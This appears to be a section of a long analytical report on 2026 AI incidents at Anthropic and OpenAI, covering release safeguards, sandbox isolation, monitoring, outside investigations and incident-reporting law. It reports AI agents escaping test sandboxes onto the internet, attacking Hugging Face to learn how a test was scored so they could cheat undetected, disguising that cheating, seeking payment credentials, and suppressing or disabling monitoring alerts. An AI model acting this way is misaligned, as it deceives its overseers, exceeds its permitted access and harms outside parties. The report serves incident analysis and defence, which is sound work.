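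IANS's *OpenAI's Postmortem Recasts the Hugging Face Breach as an Incident Response Failure* (2026), from a security advisory firm, argues that OpenAI's report exposed significant gaps in monitoring and governance. The firm's experts also criticized OpenAI for not saying which standards and controls the industry should adopt. The first criticism is well founded, but recommending industry standards is too much to expect of a post-mortem. One company's account of one incident can supply evidence for a standard, and it would be more useful for that purpose with more detail about decisions and less general advice.

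The companies have given some reasons for holding material back. Anthropic said in July that it was withholding most transcripts to protect the organisations its models had attacked, and it later released the full Mythos 5 transcript. Protecting those organisations is a good reason to remove names and technical details that would help another attacker, but it doesn't apply to what Anthropic's staff had agreed with Irregular. OpenAI said its report was about technical lessons and that it was reviewing its response processes separately. That is reasonable for a report that came out five weeks after the disclosure, provided OpenAI also publishes the other review.

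Legal risk may be another reason, although neither company has cited it. OpenAI said outside lawyers took part in its response, assisted by the security firm CrowdStrike. A sentence explaining that an employee saw a danger and dismissed it could help other companies, but it could also help anyone suing OpenAI.

The strongest argument for secrecy is that the blameless method depends on candor, and people may speak less freely in an interview if they expect to read their words in the news. NASA dealt with this by publishing the reports without names, and The Chief I/O recommends replacing names with job titles or pseudonyms in company post-mortems. Job titles protect people less when only two or three engineers were on call that night. But OpenAI has already published what those engineers advised, and adding what they believed at the time would probably make them look better.

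## Release checks and technical safeguards

When a safeguard relies on someone paying attention, the busy day that leads one person to make a mistake is also likely to lead the safeguard to miss it, so it makes sense to rank safeguards by how little attention they need. Factory safety engineers use a similar ranking, called the hierarchy of controls. They remove a dangerous machine if they can, fence it off if they can't, and use warnings and protective gloves as a last resort.

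| Safeguard | Example | What it checks | When it runs | How it fails |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Remove the hazard | The build never puts a source map in the public package's folder | Nothing, because the hazard isn't there | Always | Someone brings the hazard back for a good reason, such as debugging |
| Make the safe setting the default | New storage is private; new test machines are offline | Nothing, but forgetting a setting does no harm | Whenever someone creates something new | Someone changes the default or grants too many exceptions |
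| Block automatically | A program refuses to publish a package that contains an unexpected file | Whatever its author thought of | On every release | The author didn't foresee the fault, the program has a bug, or people override it |
| Require a second person | A colleague approves each release | Whatever the colleague looks at | Before publication | The colleague trusts the first person and approves without looking |
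| Use a checklist | "Compare the package size with the last release" | The steps on the list | When someone opens it | People tick boxes from habit or skip the list when they are late |
| Train | A course on how packaging works | Nothing at the time of the release | Weeks or years earlier | People forget, and training can't prevent slips |

Anthropic could have removed the hazard and still used source maps. The build could have sent each map to an internal store instead of the folder that npm packs. An allow-list would also have left the map out by default, and a program that inspects the finished package could have blocked the release if the allow-list was wrong.

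Defaults matter for test machines too. EconoTimes' *Irregular CEO Says Setup Error Gave AI Tests Internet Access* reports that Dan Lahav, who runs Irregular, said in November 2026 that the isolation controls had not been configured for the tests and that his company fixed this the same day. At least one environment had been open for about six months by then. Lahav's account makes a wrong setting a more likely cause than a misunderstanding, although it doesn't explain why nobody had configured the controls. It also suggests that staff had to switch isolation on. If isolation had been the default, the same lapse would have left the machines offline, and somebody would soon have complained if a test had needed the internet.

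Even the safeguards at the top of the table depend on people. Someone has to choose the default or write the blocking rule, and a mistake in either affects every release until someone notices. But they only have to get it right once, and colleagues can test the result before anyone relies on it.

### Checks before publication

The best time to inspect a package is after the pipeline has built it and before anyone publishes it. A program can open the exact archive the company is about to upload, compare its files and total size with those of the last approved release, and search inside each file for the text of a source map. The size comparison is crude, but it can catch mistakes nobody predicted. It would probably have flagged a stray file of roughly 60 megabytes even if the person who wrote the check didn't know about source maps.

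Such an inspection can fail in at least three ways:

- Someone rebuilds the package after the inspection, so the company publishes a different archive from the one it checked. Comparing a digital fingerprint of the two archives prevents this.
- An engineer in a hurry publishes from a laptop and bypasses the pipeline. The company can prevent this by giving only the pipeline the credentials for publishing.
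- The program automatically treats the latest release as the new standard. If a stray file gets through once, the program will then expect it every time.

Scans for secrets look for text that resembles a key. Many services begin their keys with a fixed prefix, which makes them easy to recognise. For other keys, a scanner has to look for long strings that seem random, which raises more false alarms. The scan can run on the programmer's computer, on new code when it reaches the shared repository, and on the finished package. The earliest scan is the most valuable because it can stop a key before it enters the repository's history.

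Scanners miss keys in unfamiliar formats and in places they don't search. Keys that expire after an hour are safer, since a leaked one will usually have expired by the time a stranger finds it. Anthropic now asks the organisations that test its unreleased models to keep the model access keys outside the test environment, so a program inside can't steal them.

Two-person approval is most useful for decisions that software can't make, such as whether there is a good reason to override a blocked release. It can also prevent violations, because someone who wants to break a rule has to persuade a colleague. But software has to enforce the approval requirement. xAI already required a review of changes to Grok's prompt when an employee bypassed that review in May 2025.

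Routine approval of every release is a weak safeguard, because an approver who has seen 200 clean packages in a row has little reason to study the next one carefully. Researchers found that code reviewers similarly became less careful as output grew.

### Checks on settings and connections

A company can write its configuration rules as a program that rejects rule-breaking changes before anyone applies them. One rule might forbid public storage areas except those on a list of exceptions, each with an owner and an expiry date. Anthropic already has an automated review of changes to its infrastructure code.

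In its August 2026 technical report, OpenAI warned that security gaps can come from several seemingly unrelated changes over days or weeks, or from someone who changes a system without realising that it matters for security. Each of those changes might pass a review, so a company also has to test its live systems regularly, preferably from outside. For a store of website drafts, the test could simply request the list of files without logging in and raise an alarm if the request succeeds.

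Such a test would have found Anthropic's drafts only if someone had included the outside content management system in it. Companies often forget about systems that belong to a supplier or that one team set up years ago, and software can check only the systems someone has configured it to check.

A network that blocks outbound traffic by default drops every connection a machine tries to make unless the destination is on an allow-list. The block applies continuously, regardless of the instructions or assumptions of the program on the machine. Anthropic configured its own computing clusters this way during its spring security effort, but that didn't protect tests on Irregular's machines.

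Blocking a machine's direct internet access can also give false confidence if an approved destination has wider access than the machine itself. OpenAI's technical report makes the general point that a machine without direct internet access isn't isolated if it can reach shared services that offer another way out. Anyone checking the isolation therefore has to consider every service the machine can reach, as well as the machine's own settings.

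### What one check does to the yearly risk

The daily release team with one error in 1,000 releases had a yearly risk of 1 − 0.999^260, or about 23%. Suppose the team adds an automatic check that catches 95% of errors, so that 5% get through:

- Rate of bad releases: 0.001 × 0.05 = 0.00005, or 1 in 20,000.
- Yearly risk: 1 − (1 − 0.00005)^260 ≈ 1.3%.

This assumes that the check works equally well on every error. But suppose 10% of errors have a common cause that also defeats the check. For example, a check that takes its list of forbidden files from `.npmignore` will approve a stray file whenever `.npmignore` is incomplete. All of those errors get through, along with 5% of the rest:

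- Share of errors that get through: 0.10 + (0.90 × 0.05) = 0.145.
- Rate of bad releases: 0.001 × 0.145 = 0.000145, or about 1 in 6,900.
- Yearly risk: 1 − (1 − 0.000145)^260 ≈ 3.7%.

The common cause almost triples the risk, to 3.7%, which is still far lower than 23%. The same method gives the risk for other arrangements. All the catch rates are illustrative.

| Arrangement | Errors that get through | Yearly risk |
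|---|---|---|
| No check | 100% | 23% |
| An approver who catches half of the errors | 50% | 12% |
| One automatic check, no common cause | 5% | 1.3% |
| One automatic check, 10% of errors defeat it | 14.5% | 3.7% |
| Two automatic checks, the same 10% defeat both | 10.2% | 2.6% |
| One automatic check, 5% of errors defeat it | 9.8% | 2.5% |

If a team with a yearly risk of 3.7% adds another check with the same weakness, the risk falls only to 2.6%, and further checks of that kind would hardly reduce it. Halving the risk from the shared weakness helps slightly more than adding any number of such checks. In the `.npmignore` example, this could mean giving the check its own list of the files that the product needs.

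The calculation also assumes that people act on every alarm. If they override one correct alarm in ten, the share of errors that gets through is 0.05 + (0.95 × 0.10) = 0.145, the same as with the common cause. Such overrides could easily happen. If the check wrongly stops 2% of good releases, the team will deal with about five false alarms a year and a real one only about every four years.

### More automation or more process

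After the Claude Code leak, Cherny said he preferred adding automation, with Claude checking the results, over adding process, such as extra sign-offs. Paz's image of a vault that needs several keys suggests the opposite approach, but the two can be combined, since some of the keys could be automatic checks.

Cherny has a strong case for automating packaging. A person got a manual step wrong, and a program would perform that step the same way every time. Extra sign-offs would also slow every release, giving people a reason to avoid the sign-offs or put more changes into each release.

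The weaker part of his proposal is having Claude check the results. Claude writes most of Anthropic's code, so if it wrote an incomplete packaging rule, it might overlook the same gap in review. An AI monitor can also be misled by what it reads. An ordinary program can compare two lists of files more cheaply and predictably, so it is a better choice for the final check that can block a release. Claude could still help spot oddities that no rule covers.

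Automated checks can fail to stop a harmful change, as they did in two well-known outages in 2024. Neither outage was a security incident in the sense used here.

On 19 July 2024, the security company CrowdStrike sent a faulty configuration file to computers running its software, and about 8.5 million Windows machines crashed. CrowdStrike withdrew the file after 78 minutes, but many machines couldn't restart properly until someone repaired them by hand.

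CrowdStrike's analysis found that the crash occurred because the new file relied on a feature defined as having 21 inputs, but the program on customers' computers supplied only 20. An automatic validator had approved the file because both were based on the wrong assumption that the program would supply 21 inputs, which makes this a common-cause failure. Earlier tests had missed the mismatch because they accepted any value for the last input, so the program never had to read it.

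Another approval would probably have changed nothing, because the approver would have needed to know about the missing input to catch the problem. Loading the file on an ordinary Windows computer would have revealed the crash almost immediately.

A staged rollout would also have limited the damage. The company first sends a change to a small share of machines, then expands the release only if measures such as the crash rate stay normal. If they don't, automatic rollback can restore the previous version. CrowdStrike already released its main program in stages, but not this kind of file. If it had sent the file to 1% of the affected machines and stopped there, about 85,000 would have crashed instead of 8.5 million. It later began staging these files too.

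Gradual rollouts can also fail, as OpenAI's outage on 11 December 2024 showed. Engineers had installed a telemetry service, which measures how computer systems are running. The service made every machine in a cluster send resource-intensive requests to the system that controls the cluster. In the largest clusters, these requests overloaded the control system, disrupting ChatGPT and OpenAI's other services for more than four hours.

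OpenAI had tested the change on a cluster too small for the problem to appear. On the large clusters, stored network addresses kept services working for a while, which hid the damage as the rollout continued. Monitoring detected the problem minutes before customers did, but engineers couldn't quickly remove the telemetry service because they needed the control system it had overloaded.

A staged rollout therefore has to wait longer between stages than a fault takes to appear, and rollback mustn't depend on anything the change could break. OpenAI promised better monitoring of rollouts and emergency access to the control system. Like CrowdStrike's remedies, these were mostly technical, which supports Cherny's preference. But both companies had trusted automated tests that differed from real use in an important way, and someone has to look for such differences.

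Staged rollouts would have done little to limit the Claude Code leak. The program worked normally, so nothing would have triggered a rollback, and one download during the first stage would have been enough to copy the source.

Cherny's preference is also less suited to decisions that need judgement. In June 2026, OpenAI's staff needed a clear rule about who could stop the test more than they needed another alert, so more process would probably have helped.

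### What Anthropic and OpenAI changed in August 2026

After the July incidents, Anthropic paused outside organisations' hacking tests of its unreleased models. It resumed them after asking every organisation that tests such models with reduced safeguards to follow a set of rules with four main parts. Anthropic says it also follows the rules internally.

By default, the test runs in a sandbox without internet access, connected only to the model. The partner has to verify this isolation before every evaluation. Beforehand, the partner also asks the model to look for weaknesses in the sandbox and then try to escape, under close human supervision and ideally inside a second sandbox. If a test needs the internet, Anthropic and the partner first work out whether they can reliably detect and stop a run that goes beyond its scope. This rule would have required AISI to reconsider its decision to leave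 internet access on.

**Solvable tasks.** The partner has to confirm that each task is solvable in principle, because agents with an impossible task often look for a way around it. OpenAI's ExploitGym test provides evidence for this rule. According to OpenAI, no model had ever solved 198 of the test's 898 tasks, and 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on their improvised message board were among those 198. An unsolved task was about 47 times as likely to come up there as a solved one. Some of the unsolved tasks may have been very hard rather than impossible, so confirming that a solution exists wouldn't remove all of the pressure to look for a way around a task.

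**Explicit scope.** Every prompt has to specify the targets, permitted actions and limits on network access. Anthropic wants those limits phrased as instructions ("You should not access the internet") rather than claims ("You do not have internet access"). If someone misconfigures the machine's network isolation, the claim becomes false but the instruction still applies, so the same mistake doesn't remove both safeguards.

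A monitor given the exercise's scope checks the model's reasoning, actions and network traffic in real time. If the model goes outside that scope, the monitor alerts a person and ends the exercise.

The published rules don't say who checks that partners follow them. A program that tests the connection and automatically blocks runs on machines that are online could satisfy the written rule on verification, but so could a checklist on which an engineer merely ticks "isolation verified".

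OpenAI concentrated on its own infrastructure. According to its technical report, it planned to run high-risk work in isolated virtual machines behind two separate layers of network controls, one around the sandbox and one around the whole cluster. Programs in the virtual machines wouldn't be able to change those controls. OpenAI also planned to restrict or replace the shared services those programs could reach, and to have its own models regularly test the isolation.

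Two layers protect against a common-cause failure only if they are separate. If both take their approved destinations from the same file, one wrong entry can make both allow a destination they should block. OpenAI calls the layers independent but doesn't explain how it keeps their settings separate.

The plan also included tools for stopping tests anywhere in the company. OpenAI announced that it now required monitoring software to read the chain of thought in all training and tests in which models at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol use tools. If followed, this requirement closes the gap in monitoring coverage from July.

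### Whether the changes have worked

The evidence for Anthropic's measures comes mostly from tests on its own past incidents. The live monitors did well in these tests, and the filters that block dangerous autonomous actions in products such as Claude Code would have stopped two of the three incidents Anthropic studied closely. These results are encouraging, but Anthropic built the live monitors after learning about the incidents, so the monitors may do worse on new ones.

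It will take time to learn whether the rules for partners work. If the old incident rate was 1 in 10,000 runs, the upper limit that Irregular gave, companies would need about 30,000 runs without an incident to be reasonably confident that the rate had fallen. Those that run thousands of tests before each release could reach that number fairly soon, but the result would mean little unless they also searched the records properly for incidents.

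In September, weeks after OpenAI introduced its new controls, a configuration error gave a research model limited internet access, according to The Jakarta Post's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026). Forkast's *OpenAI Paused RL Training After a Model Found the Internet* (2026) reported that monitoring flagged the breach in 15 minutes. But the automatic shutdown failed, and the model kept running for another two and a half hours.

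Detection had improved a lot since July, when agents regained internet access 11 days before OpenAI recognised that something was wrong, but prevention and shutdown both failed. Either the September alert wasn't severe enough to trigger OpenAI's 30-minute pause rule, or the rule, which relied on people as a backup, was also too slow. OpenAI was still developing its shutdown tools in August, so the failure may reflect an unfinished system more than a flawed plan. A drill in which someone deliberately triggered the alarm could have found the fault without a model reaching the internet.

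OpenAI paused training after the breach. Later that month, OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* proposed that developers should have to produce structured safety documentation before continuing any reinforcement learning run with a frontier model. Ideally, this would be a safety case, an evidence-based argument about risk like those used in aviation and nuclear power, although OpenAI acknowledged that AI companies can't yet match the rigour of those industries. The usefulness of such a document depends heavily on how carefully people write and read it. It would be more useful if it had to include the result of a recent shutdown drill.

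KSL's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training with enhanced security, no internet access* reported that OpenAI had barred internet access for its frontier models when it resumed training on 23 October. This is a stronger safeguard than deciding case by case which training tasks may use the internet. But it can make tasks impossible if nobody copies the necessary material into the sandbox. The OpenAI agent that tried to get online in May had such a task, a spreadsheet that depended on online documents it couldn't open.

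OpenAI's *Securing our frontier model training environment* describes the new offline environments and how the company had its strongest models attack their boundaries. The attacks revealed escapes from virtual machines, new paths to the internet and communication between tasks that OpenAI had meant to isolate. Finding such weaknesses in a test is much better than learning about them from another company. In November, EconoTimes' *OpenAI tightens model safeguards after security incident* reported that OpenAI had concluded that isolation alone couldn't contain its most capable models, so it was monitoring all internal model use that involved tools. The attack tests are also insufficient alone, because the next model may find a weakness that today's models can't. OpenAI will have to repeat them with each new model, ideally before that model begins its own training runs.

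## Outside investigation and legal duties after an incident

Most public accounts of these incidents come from the companies themselves. Their staff know the systems and can start investigating immediately, but they may share the false assumption that led to the incident, as when Anthropic first searched only the tests it believed had been online. They also work for the people whose decisions they are examining, so an employee who concludes that an executive should have delayed a release may have to report that to the same executive.

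### How aviation separates investigation from punishment

When an airliner crashes in the United States, the National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) investigates. The board is independent of the Federal Aviation Administration, so it can criticise the regulator as well as the airline. It can demand records and testimony, but it can't fine anyone or suspend a licence. Under international rules, the sole purpose of its accident investigations is to prevent further accidents, not to apportion blame or liability.

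American law also bars the board's reports from civil suits for damages. Victims can still sue, and the FAA can still punish a reckless pilot, but both must build their own cases from the underlying facts.

The National Transportation Safety Board relies on the expertise of engineers lent by the manufacturers and airlines it investigates. But the board decides what to investigate and what to publish, and an airline can't refuse to take part.

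No AI investigator has comparable powers. METR, a research group that has worked with both OpenAI and Anthropic, wants companies to log their incidents and have independent researchers lead or review investigations of the worst ones. According to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations*, the researchers would need to run the models involved, read complete transcripts, interview staff and search training data. METR acknowledges this could take months.

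### Six days at OpenAI

The inquiry at OpenAI was much shorter. Two METR employees and Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, spent six days on OpenAI's premises. According to *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026), OpenAI first invited them for two days from 29 July. It invited them back on 5–6 August, mainly to clarify how it had compiled the data, and on 15–16 August, to give them a more complete dataset.

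The three investigators received about 1,300 transcripts and more than 70,000 messages and files that the agents had exchanged. They couldn't read all of it, so they delegated much of the analysis to AI agents, which they describe as often unreliable.

The inquiry corrected early reports suggesting that OpenAI's agents had attacked Hugging Face to steal test answers. Investigators found that the agents were mainly trying to learn how the test was scored, so that they could cheat without being disqualified. Hiding the answers better would therefore have left much of the reason for the attack in place.

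The inquiry reveals far less about OpenAI's employees. OpenAI set the period as 26 June to 13 July, and nearly all the transcripts dated from 7 July or later. According to Greenblatt's summary (2026), the agreement excluded the effectiveness of safeguards, the extent of the security compromise, and the quality of OpenAI's own investigation and planned remedies. The on-call staff made their decision on 27 June, within the period, but the inquiry didn't cover it because its questions concerned the agents' behaviour. The investigators also didn't see OpenAI's report before publication, so they didn't verify its account of what staff knew and decided.

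OpenAI could redact any non-public information except the general scope and terms of the inquiry. The investigators state that OpenAI removed nothing important to their conclusions, apart from redactions they noted. The company limited them to thirty verbatim excerpts of the agents' reasoning, although their private report to it had more than 100.

METR took no payment, but it used about $400,000 of free access to OpenAI's models for its experiments. That seems a minor conflict of interest compared with the investigators' worry, which they disclosed, that their report might discourage companies from inviting outsiders in future. NTSB investigators don't have this worry because they don't depend on invitations. Wijk and colleagues admit that the worry influenced judgement calls during drafting and redaction, but they stand by their conclusions.

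### METR's terms at Anthropic

Anthropic agreed to a longer investigation by METR of its four hacking-test incidents. METR has an initial eight weeks, which can be extended by mutual agreement. It can read transcripts from outside the period of the incidents and interview employees, who may share confidential information.

Anthropic announced the agreement in September, so an eight-week period starting then would have ended in early November. In late November, METR's list of publications, *Updates*, still included no report on the incidents. The list is incomplete, since it omits the OpenAI inquiry, but there is no sign that METR has published its results.

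METR's other recent work at Anthropic had quite different terms:

| Work | Access | Anthropic's control over publication |
|---|---|---|
| Review of part of a risk report, October 2026 | Anthropic's internal version of the report | It could veto or redact the review, but did neither |
| Embedded team, announced in October 2026 | Company laptops, office space and internal tools | No veto; redactions only in narrow categories |
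| Study of how much AI speeds up Anthropic's research, November 2026 | Extensive | It could redact any non-public information, and removed most of the key evidence |

*Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026) gives the terms of the first. In *An update on independent evaluators* (2026), Anthropic promises the embedded team "employee-like access". Сизов (2026) reports that six researchers may publicly comment on whether a redaction was justified, in the Ukrainian news report *Anthropic дозволяє незалежним дослідникам зазирнути «під капот» з доступом на рівні співробітників*.

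Redaction can matter a great deal even when investigators have good access. In *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), METR could freely share its highest-level conclusions about risk, but Anthropic removed a majority of the evidence METR had found most informative, explaining that it could help rival developers. That may well be true, but readers have to take much of the reasoning on trust.

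### Whether METR is independent enough

*Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* (SE Gyges, 2026) argues that METR is not a meaningful check because it has too few staff, is socially too close to the AI companies, and depends on access that Anthropic can withdraw. METR disclosed that some of its employees have strong social ties to AI company staff, and that it works from a shared research centre that also hosts some AI company staff. SE Gyges points out that an accountant who had lived with or dated the people they were auditing would normally have a conflict of interest.

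METR could address the social ties by keeping certain employees off certain investigations. It can't do much about the company's power to revoke access, because fixing that would require a law or a contract that the company can't easily end. The essay is about Anthropic, but the same objection applies at OpenAI, where the investigators' access also depended on the company's permission.

Access to staff helps outside investigators only if those staff feel free to talk. The dispute over Tomek Korbak's dismissal from OpenAI, which he linked to his communication with METR, may make his former colleagues more careful about what they tell future investigators.

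Cotra (2026), one of the three investigators at OpenAI, thinks talk of "auditing" is premature. In *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, she argues that companies don't make standardised claims that an auditor could verify about the risk of losing control of AI. Her argument is convincing for that risk but much less so for process failures. An auditor can check whether a test machine can reach the internet, or whether a company tests its shutdown tools, without a mature science of AI.

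### Letters from Congress

Members of Congress have also asked for answers. On 2 April 2026, two days after the Claude Code leak, Representative Josh Gottheimer, a New Jersey Democrat, wrote to Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei. He argued that Claude was critical to national security and that competitors could replicate it. Axios' *Gottheimer presses Anthropic on source code leaks* reports that he asked about Claude's capabilities, the risks of malicious use and further attacks by outsiders. Those concerns are reasonable, but because the leak involved no attacker, it would have been more relevant to ask which release step had failed and what Anthropic had changed after the first leak.

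The letter about the hacking tests was more precise. Rep. Casar's office (2026) published it on 10 August, signed by Greg Casar, a Texas Democrat, and 21 other members. They asked 17 numbered questions, many with several parts, and requested public release of the logs. Anthropic replied on 24 August, the deadline. In a second letter on 2 September, Casar (2026) called the reply insufficient and wrote that Anthropic hadn't fully answered most of the questions. About a week later, Anthropic's public assessment supplied some of the missing information.

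| Request | Reply of 24 August, according to Casar | Anthropic's assessment in September |
|---|---|---|
| Release the logs | Not released | Published the full Mythos 5 transcript |
| Confirm whether the three incidents were the only ones | Not fully answered | Disclosed a fourth, from January |
| Explain how a model had tried to get money | Not fully answered | It tried payment-service credentials and looked for cryptocurrency |
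| Provide evidence, beyond the models' own reasoning, that they believed they were in a simulation | Mentioned experiments but gave few results | Published results and withdrew the original claim |
| Count how often internal models had left their sandboxes in the past year | Not addressed | Reported that a wider search had found no other cases as serious |

In their fourth request, the members cited Anthropic's own research showing that a model's written reasoning often omits what drives its behaviour, and asked why the company had relied on such reasoning. Anthropic conceded the point a month later. The letter may not have caused the correction, since Anthropic was already running experiments by 24 August, but outsiders had correctly identified the weak step.

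Casar also asked whether anybody at Anthropic or Irregular had noticed unexpected network traffic before 23 July, and who, if anyone, was responsible for reading the network logs. The answers would show whether the monitoring failed or never existed. He set a deadline of 15 September, but an individual member of Congress can't force a company to answer without a subpoena, which a committee can issue.

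### California's lawsuit

A court can order a company to hand over documents, and OpenAI may now have to do so. Huo (2026) reports in *California sues OpenAI over hacking risks* that California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, began investigating the company after the Hugging Face attack. He sued on 16 November under state unfair competition and public nuisance laws. He wants a judge to order changes to OpenAI's practices, impose civil penalties and make the company give up profits from the conduct he alleges.

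In his *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief*, California Attorney General Bonta argues that the attack was "entirely foreseeable". He alleges that OpenAI used a flawed environment, without proper oversight, to test models it knew were dangerous, and that it ignored or missed signs that agents had escaped. He also alleges that the company assured the public that such tests were strictly controlled.

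The word "entirely" overstates how foreseeable the incident was, because nobody at OpenAI could have predicted the target or the exact route, which depended on previously unknown software flaws. But courts usually ask whether the general kind of harm was foreseeable, and Bonta has a strong case that it was. Executives had received a warning about monitoring months before, and by late May a team had seen agents communicating without authorisation. A judge will still have to avoid hindsight bias when deciding how clear those signs were.

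OpenAI's spokesperson, Drew Pusateri, replied that the suit seems to single out the company over a challenge that every major AI lab has identified. That is a fair complaint about whom Bonta chose to sue, but other companies' incidents don't show that OpenAI took enough care, and a common problem is, if anything, easier to foresee.

### More careful or less candid

Without liability, a company that runs a risky test gets the benefit while outsiders such as Hugging Face bear part of the harm. Making the company pay for that harm gives executives a reason to postpone a test until the monitoring is ready. But liability also makes it more expensive for the company to disclose an incident.

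The harder an incident is for outsiders to discover, the larger the penalty for hiding it must be to make disclosure the cheaper choice. Suppose a company would pay $10 million for an incident it disclosed, and outsiders would have a one in ten chance of discovering the incident if it stayed silent. If the penalty is the same either way, silence has an expected cost of $1 million. The penalty for hiding the incident would have to exceed $100 million for disclosure to be cheaper. This hypothetical calculation leaves out companies' concern for their reputation and, sometimes, for doing the right thing.

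*California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack* (Boone, 2026) reports that California Attorney General Rob Bonta cites OpenAI's own October disclosure that internal agents could suppress monitoring alerts and disable monitoring. Lawyers at another company could easily conclude from this that the company should publish less. OpenAI had less choice about disclosing the original attack, because Hugging Face had already announced the break-in and contacted the FBI.

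Evidence from medicine is mixed. In 2020 Michelle Mello and colleagues reviewed 37 studies of malpractice liability and found that most showed no link between a higher risk of being sued and better care. A 2010 study by Allen Kachalia and colleagues offers some support for candour. After the University of Michigan's hospitals began disclosing errors and offering compensation, the monthly rate of lawsuits fell from 2.13 to 0.75 per 100,000 patient encounters. The study had no control group, and its result may not carry over to AI companies, because attorneys general may be less forgiving of disclosed errors than injured patients are.

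Drawing on aviation practice, a law could keep a company's voluntary incident report out of suits for damages while leaving the original logs, emails and witnesses available as evidence. If the law also imposed heavy penalties for concealment, companies would risk less by being candid but could still be held liable for carelessness.

### What companies have to report

Three sets of rules specifically require some AI companies to report serious incidents. Two are state laws that cover developers that have trained a model with more than 10^26 computing operations, and New York's applies only to those with annual revenue above $500 million. The third is the EU's AI Act, which requires incident reports without undue delay. Companies can use the voluntary European code of practice for general-purpose AI to show that they comply with the Act. The code's safety chapter covers models that pose "systemic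 risk", which the Act presumes for models trained with more than 10^25 operations.

| Rules | What triggers a report | Deadline |
|---|---|---|
| California's SB 53, in force since January 2026 | Theft of model weights or loss of control that causes death or injury; harm from a catastrophic risk; some cases of a model deceiving its developer | 15 days from discovery; 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury |
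| New York's RAISE Act, in force from January 2027 | Broadly the same events as in California | 72 hours after determining that an incident occurred |
| EU code of practice, published in July 2025 | Serious harm to people, property, fundamental rights or critical infrastructure; serious cybersecurity breaches | 2 days for critical infrastructure, 5 for cybersecurity breaches, 10 for a death, 15 for most other serious harm |

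California's law sets a high threshold. It defines "catastrophic risk" as, roughly, a risk that one incident will cause more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in damage. The theft of a model's weights counts only if somebody is hurt. The deception category applies only outside tests designed to provoke deception, and only if the behaviour shows a materially greater catastrophic risk. OpenAI's agents tried to disguise their cheating, which might qualify, but Greenblatt reports that they rarely seemed motivated to deceive humans. The European code fits the Hugging Face attack better because it explicitly covers cyberattacks.

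The Claude Code leak would almost certainly have fallen outside all three. It exposed the software around a model rather than the weights, and nobody was hurt. Laws on personal data wouldn't have applied either, since Anthropic said the leak exposed no customer data. American listed companies must disclose a cybersecurity incident within four business days of deciding it is material, and the rule can cover accidents, but Anthropic was privately held in March 2026.

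That gap does little damage, because the leak was public within hours. Incidents that only the company can see are a bigger problem. All these deadlines start when a company learns of an incident or of its model's part in it, so Anthropic couldn't have missed one during the roughly seven months before it learned of its January break-in. A duty to keep and check network logs would have done more to reveal the break-in than a shorter deadline. A confidential near-miss reporting scheme like NASA's could also collect cases where someone found an open connection before it caused harm.

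### Voluntary commitments

The companies have promised to disclose more than these rules require. Pusateri told Boone that OpenAI's response to the Hugging Face incident included a framework for identifying when agents depart from the company's instructions or goals. Anthropic is setting up regular reports on what it learns about model behaviour, with criteria for what to report and when. Such policies can cover failed attempts and other events below the legal thresholds. But each company writes its own criteria, can change them, and decides which events meet them.

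Signatories of the White House Accord on Super Intelligence also promise to work with independent outside auditors or evaluators. Anthropic, a signatory, is working with METR, the biosecurity organisation SecureBio and the consulting firm Accenture, and is in early discussions with Hugging Face. Under Anthropic's criteria, evaluators shouldn't hold equity in the company they assess. But Anthropic still chooses its evaluators, unlike an airline, which can't choose who investigates a crash.
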